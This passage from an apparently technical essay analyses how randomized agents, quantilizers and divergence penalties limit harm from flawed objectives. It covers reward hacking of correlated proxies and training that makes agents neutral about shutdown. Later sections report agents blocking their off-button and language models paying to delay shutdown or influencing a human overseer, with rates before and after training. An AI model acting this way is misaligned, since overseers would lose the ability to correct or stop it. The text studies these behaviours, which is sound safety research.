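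If utilities span a range $R$, a softmax agent with temperature $\tau$ never takes an action more than $\exp(R/\tau)$ times as often as the reference policy does. This cap works like the quantilizer's $1/q$ and holds for any error that keeps utilities within the range. But a quantilizer gets a higher average utility for the same cap. If the reference policy's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a softmax agent with $\tau = 0.1$ takes no action more than about 10 times as often as the reference policy, and its average utility is 0.90. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has the same cap of 10 and averages 0.95.

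The softmax agent responds more smoothly than the quantilizer to small errors. Suppose interfering has a utility of 0.89 in this example and a reference probability of 0.1 per cent. The quantilizer chooses only among actions above 0.90, so it never interferes. Errors of 0.01 can move interfering into the top tenth, which raises its probability from zero to 1 per cent. For the softmax agent, the same errors raise the probability from 0.33 per cent to at most 0.41 per cent.

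Randomness also lowers task performance. The softmax policy maximizes expected utility minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. It does at least as well on this objective as a policy that always takes the best action $b$, so its expected utility is at most $\tau \ln(1/\pi_0(b))$ below the best possible. If the reference policy takes the best action once in 1,000 times, this bound is $6.9\tau$. The actual loss can also be large. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to take each of 1,000 actions, one worth 5 and the rest worth nothing. The agent then takes the good action only 13 per cent of the time.

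To limit the factor to 2.72, designers need a temperature of at least $2e$. At that temperature, the bound on lost utility is about $16e$ in the one-in-1,000 case, whereas the value-loss lemma gives $2e$ for a strict maximizer. Strict maximization therefore has the better bound on utility, so randomizing is worthwhile only if people care more about the probability of a violation than about lost utility.

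### Adding randomness to the other designs

In the earlier utility-indifference example, the agent blocked its button once the compensation was too low by more than 5. The table adds a softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 and a reference policy that blocks the button 1 per cent of the time.

| Compensation too low by | Strict maximizer blocks | Softmax agent blocks | People's expected loss with softmax |
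|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.007% | 0.007 |
| 4.9 | never | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 5.1 | always | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 6 | always | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 60 | always | almost always | almost 100 |

The jump disappears, but a large error still does almost as much damage as before.

Randomness has a similar effect on an impact penalty. In the earlier notation, $B$ is the largest gain over the harmless baseline, $k$ the smallest penalty of a harmful action, $\lambda$ the penalty weight and $N$ the number of evaluators, each wrong by at most $e$. If $h$ is the ratio of harmful actions to baseline actions under the reference policy, the ratio for the softmax agent is at most

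$$h\,\exp\!\left(\frac{B - \lambda(k - 2Ne)}{\tau}\right).$$

With $B = k = 1$, $N = 5$, $\lambda = 2$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $h = 0.001$, a strict maximizer is safe up to an error of 0.05, but above that it may cause harm every time. The softmax agent's chance of harm is at most 0.1 per cent at an error of 0.05, 2 per cent at 0.08 and 13 per cent at 0.10.

The reference policy matters even more for deference. In the off-switch example with a fallible human, a strict maximizer with accurate beliefs always asks. A softmax agent with a temperature of 1 and a reference policy that favors neither option acts without asking 5.7 per cent of the time. But if the reference policy skips asking only once in 1,000 cases, even an agent that has completely ruled out the bad outcome acts without asking in 0.27 per cent of cases, because the small advantage it sees in acting at once can't outweigh the reference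 policy's strong tendency to ask.

### Quantilizers and impact penalties

The quantilizer's bound doesn't depend on how the agent ranks its actions, so designers can rank them by utility minus an impact penalty and keep the same guarantee. Suppose one in 1,000 actions drawn from the base distribution is harmful, and the penalty detects 90 per cent of those. With $q = 0.05$, the ordinary bound limits the chance of harm to 2 per cent. If the penalty pushes every detected harm out of the top 5 per cent, the limit falls to 0.2 per cent. However wrong the penalty is, the limit can't rise above 2 per cent.

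The combination still needs a trusted base distribution. Participants in online forums have pointed out that a very accurate model of a human might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to select from. One suggestion is to average the predictions over small changes in circumstances, such as the order in which the options appear. Another is to do without a model of humans and give each action a base probability that depends on its impact score, for example

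$$D(a) \propto \exp(-P(a)/s),$$

where $P(a)$ is the penalty and $s$ sets how quickly probability falls as impact rises.

The quantilizer's theorem still applies, but it now relies on the assumption that actions drawn in this way are rarely harmful, rather than on trust in human behaviour. This assumption holds only if harmful actions have high penalties and are not too numerous. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless actions with no penalty and 999,000 harmful ones with a penalty of 10. With $s = 1$, the harmful actions have a total base probability of 4.3 per cent, which a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ could raise to at most 43 per cent. If their penalty were 20, that maximum would be 0.002 per cent.

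Errors in the scores do less damage here than errors in a learned model of human behaviour. By the softmax bound, if each penalty is wrong by at most $\delta$, each base probability changes by a factor of at most $\exp(2\delta/s)$. The limit on expected harm grows by the same factor, however harmful the worst action is. In a learned distribution, even a small total variation error can add a lot of expected harm if the worst action is harmful enough. But under the penalty-based distribution, an action with no penalty is as likely as doing nothing, so the factory robot would copy confidential documents far more often than a careful employee would.

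Another forum proposal is to choose at random among all actions whose score is within a fixed amount of the best. This rule doesn't cap the increase in expected harm, which can be a millionfold if those actions have a total base probability of one in a million. The ordinary quantilizer does cap it, but designers still have to choose $q$ without knowing at what point further selection starts to reduce true utility.

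### Why the measure of distance matters

Limiting the chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus one, is a weaker constraint than the quantilizer's cap on probability ratios but a stronger one than the KL penalty. If no probability exceeds ten times its reference value, the KL divergence is at most 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence at most 9. The table shows how far the probability of a rare violation can rise when only one of these limits applies.

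| Limit on the change from the reference policy | A 0.1% violation can rise to | A one-in-a-million violation can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| No ratio above 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 43% | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues, who gave heavy-tailed examples in which a KL penalty fails completely, also study an agent that samples from the reference policy but keeps only results that score above a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer, and raising the threshold lowers $q$. They prove that if the errors are independent of true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds, but in the limit, selecting for high scores does not improve average true utility.

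With very light-tailed errors, true utility can instead grow without limit, as it can under a KL penalty, but this too depends on the errors being independent of true utility. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true utility but occur only for mediocre results. A high threshold then selects mediocre results with large errors, and the gain in true utility again disappears.

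A softmax agent can't use heavy-tailed scores, because the average of $\exp(U/\tau)$ is infinite at every temperature. Designers can put limits on the scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

### A chi-squared penalty on the states visited

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a bound for tasks with many steps. They assume that the training reward, or proxy, has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let $\tilde G$ be a new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

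$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit over time. To see why, split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much of it the new policy can collect.

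For $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 9$, the subtracted term is 1.31. A proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.77, but a proxy gain of 1 is compatible with a true loss of 0.34. The subtracted term is proportional to the typical size of the remainder, so the bound doesn't require a small worst-case error. However, estimating $r$ requires measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The bound applies only to average reward, so a rare violation can still become much more common, as the table shows.

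Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between policies by the states they visit because small changes in individual actions can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

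In that simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Both penalty results use the best strength for each method, which designers couldn't identify without the true reward. A neural network estimated the divergence, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate. In the language-model test, where penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a small difference given the variation between runs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework of correlated rewards.

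### Training agents to choose between shorter and longer runs

Thornley (2025) uses randomness differently in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposing to train agents to have preferences only between runs with the same length of time until shutdown. Such an agent chooses at random between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random.

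An agent with an ordinary utility function is indifferent between a short run and a long one only if their utilities are exactly equal. Under the proposal, the agent would still choose between them at random even if either run were improved. Thornley proves that these preferences, together with other conditions, produce an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the run lengths. Like the quantilizer's bound, the argument allows for a badly wrong objective, and Thornley applies it to an agent that only wants to make paperclips.

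Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a training method in which the agent repeats a task without being able to tell one attempt from another, and receives less reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. In a task with two lengths, after four long runs the reward for a fifth is multiplied by 0.81 and the reward for a short run by 1.23. They prove that every optimal policy chooses between the lengths with equal probability and does as well as possible within each.

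The experiments used agents that collect coins in small gridworlds and can press a button to delay shutdown. The measure of neutrality was the entropy of the agent's choice between two episode lengths, which is 1 when it chooses each equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with the method scored 0.99 for neutrality and collected 90 per cent of the coin value available for the length they chose. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and collected 94 per cent. When one length offered up to ten times as much reward as the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, which is the score of an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time.

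A 2026 follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to two language models and tested whether they would give up points to influence their shutdown. In one prompt, a model drafts a speech and will probably be shut down early. It can raise the probability of a later shutdown from 40 to 70 per cent, but the speech then loses a point whether shutdown comes early or late. An ordinary maximizer would make this trade because it raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but an agent that ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown would not.

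| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: average probability of paying | 62% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B: prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: average probability of paying | 42% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

After training, the models would almost never accept a lower score to influence shutdown if they always took their most likely option. If their choices were sampled from their probabilities instead, Qwen would do so at least once in ten independent opportunities like those in the test with a probability of about 97 per cent, and Llama with a probability of about 92 per cent. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, training reduced how often the model influenced a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so did not change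 the score or improved it for every run length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid such actions generally.

Thornley and colleagues argue informally that approximate neutrality is probably enough to keep an agent from paying to influence shutdown, but they give no limit on the probability that it pays. They compare a fairly neutral agent that pays for this influence to a person who chooses to flip a biased coin and then pays to bias it further. The person could have picked the preferred option directly, so training will probably remove such wasteful behaviour. However, Qwen scored 0.998 for neutrality on new tasks and still had a 30 per cent average probability of paying. A bound based on that score alone would therefore have to allow an average probability of at least 30 per cent.

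We can calculate what a bound would need in a simple case. Suppose an agent should ignore changes in the probabilities of run lengths but instead gives them a fraction $w$ of their ordinary weight. If paying shifts a probability $x$ toward a run worth $G$ more, and costs $c$ whatever the length, a strict maximizer pays once

$$w\,x\,G > c.$$

In the speech example, $x$ is 0.3, $G$ is 5 and $c$ is 1, so the agent pays once $w$ exceeds two thirds. If paying cost only 0.01, a $w$ of 0.007 would be enough. The threshold has the same form as the one for a wrong compensation under utility indifference, and it falls to zero when $c$ is zero. Thornley and colleagues therefore assume that resisting shutdown is always costly. If resistance improves the result for every run length, as the useful detour does in Carey's second game, even a perfectly neutral agent will resist.
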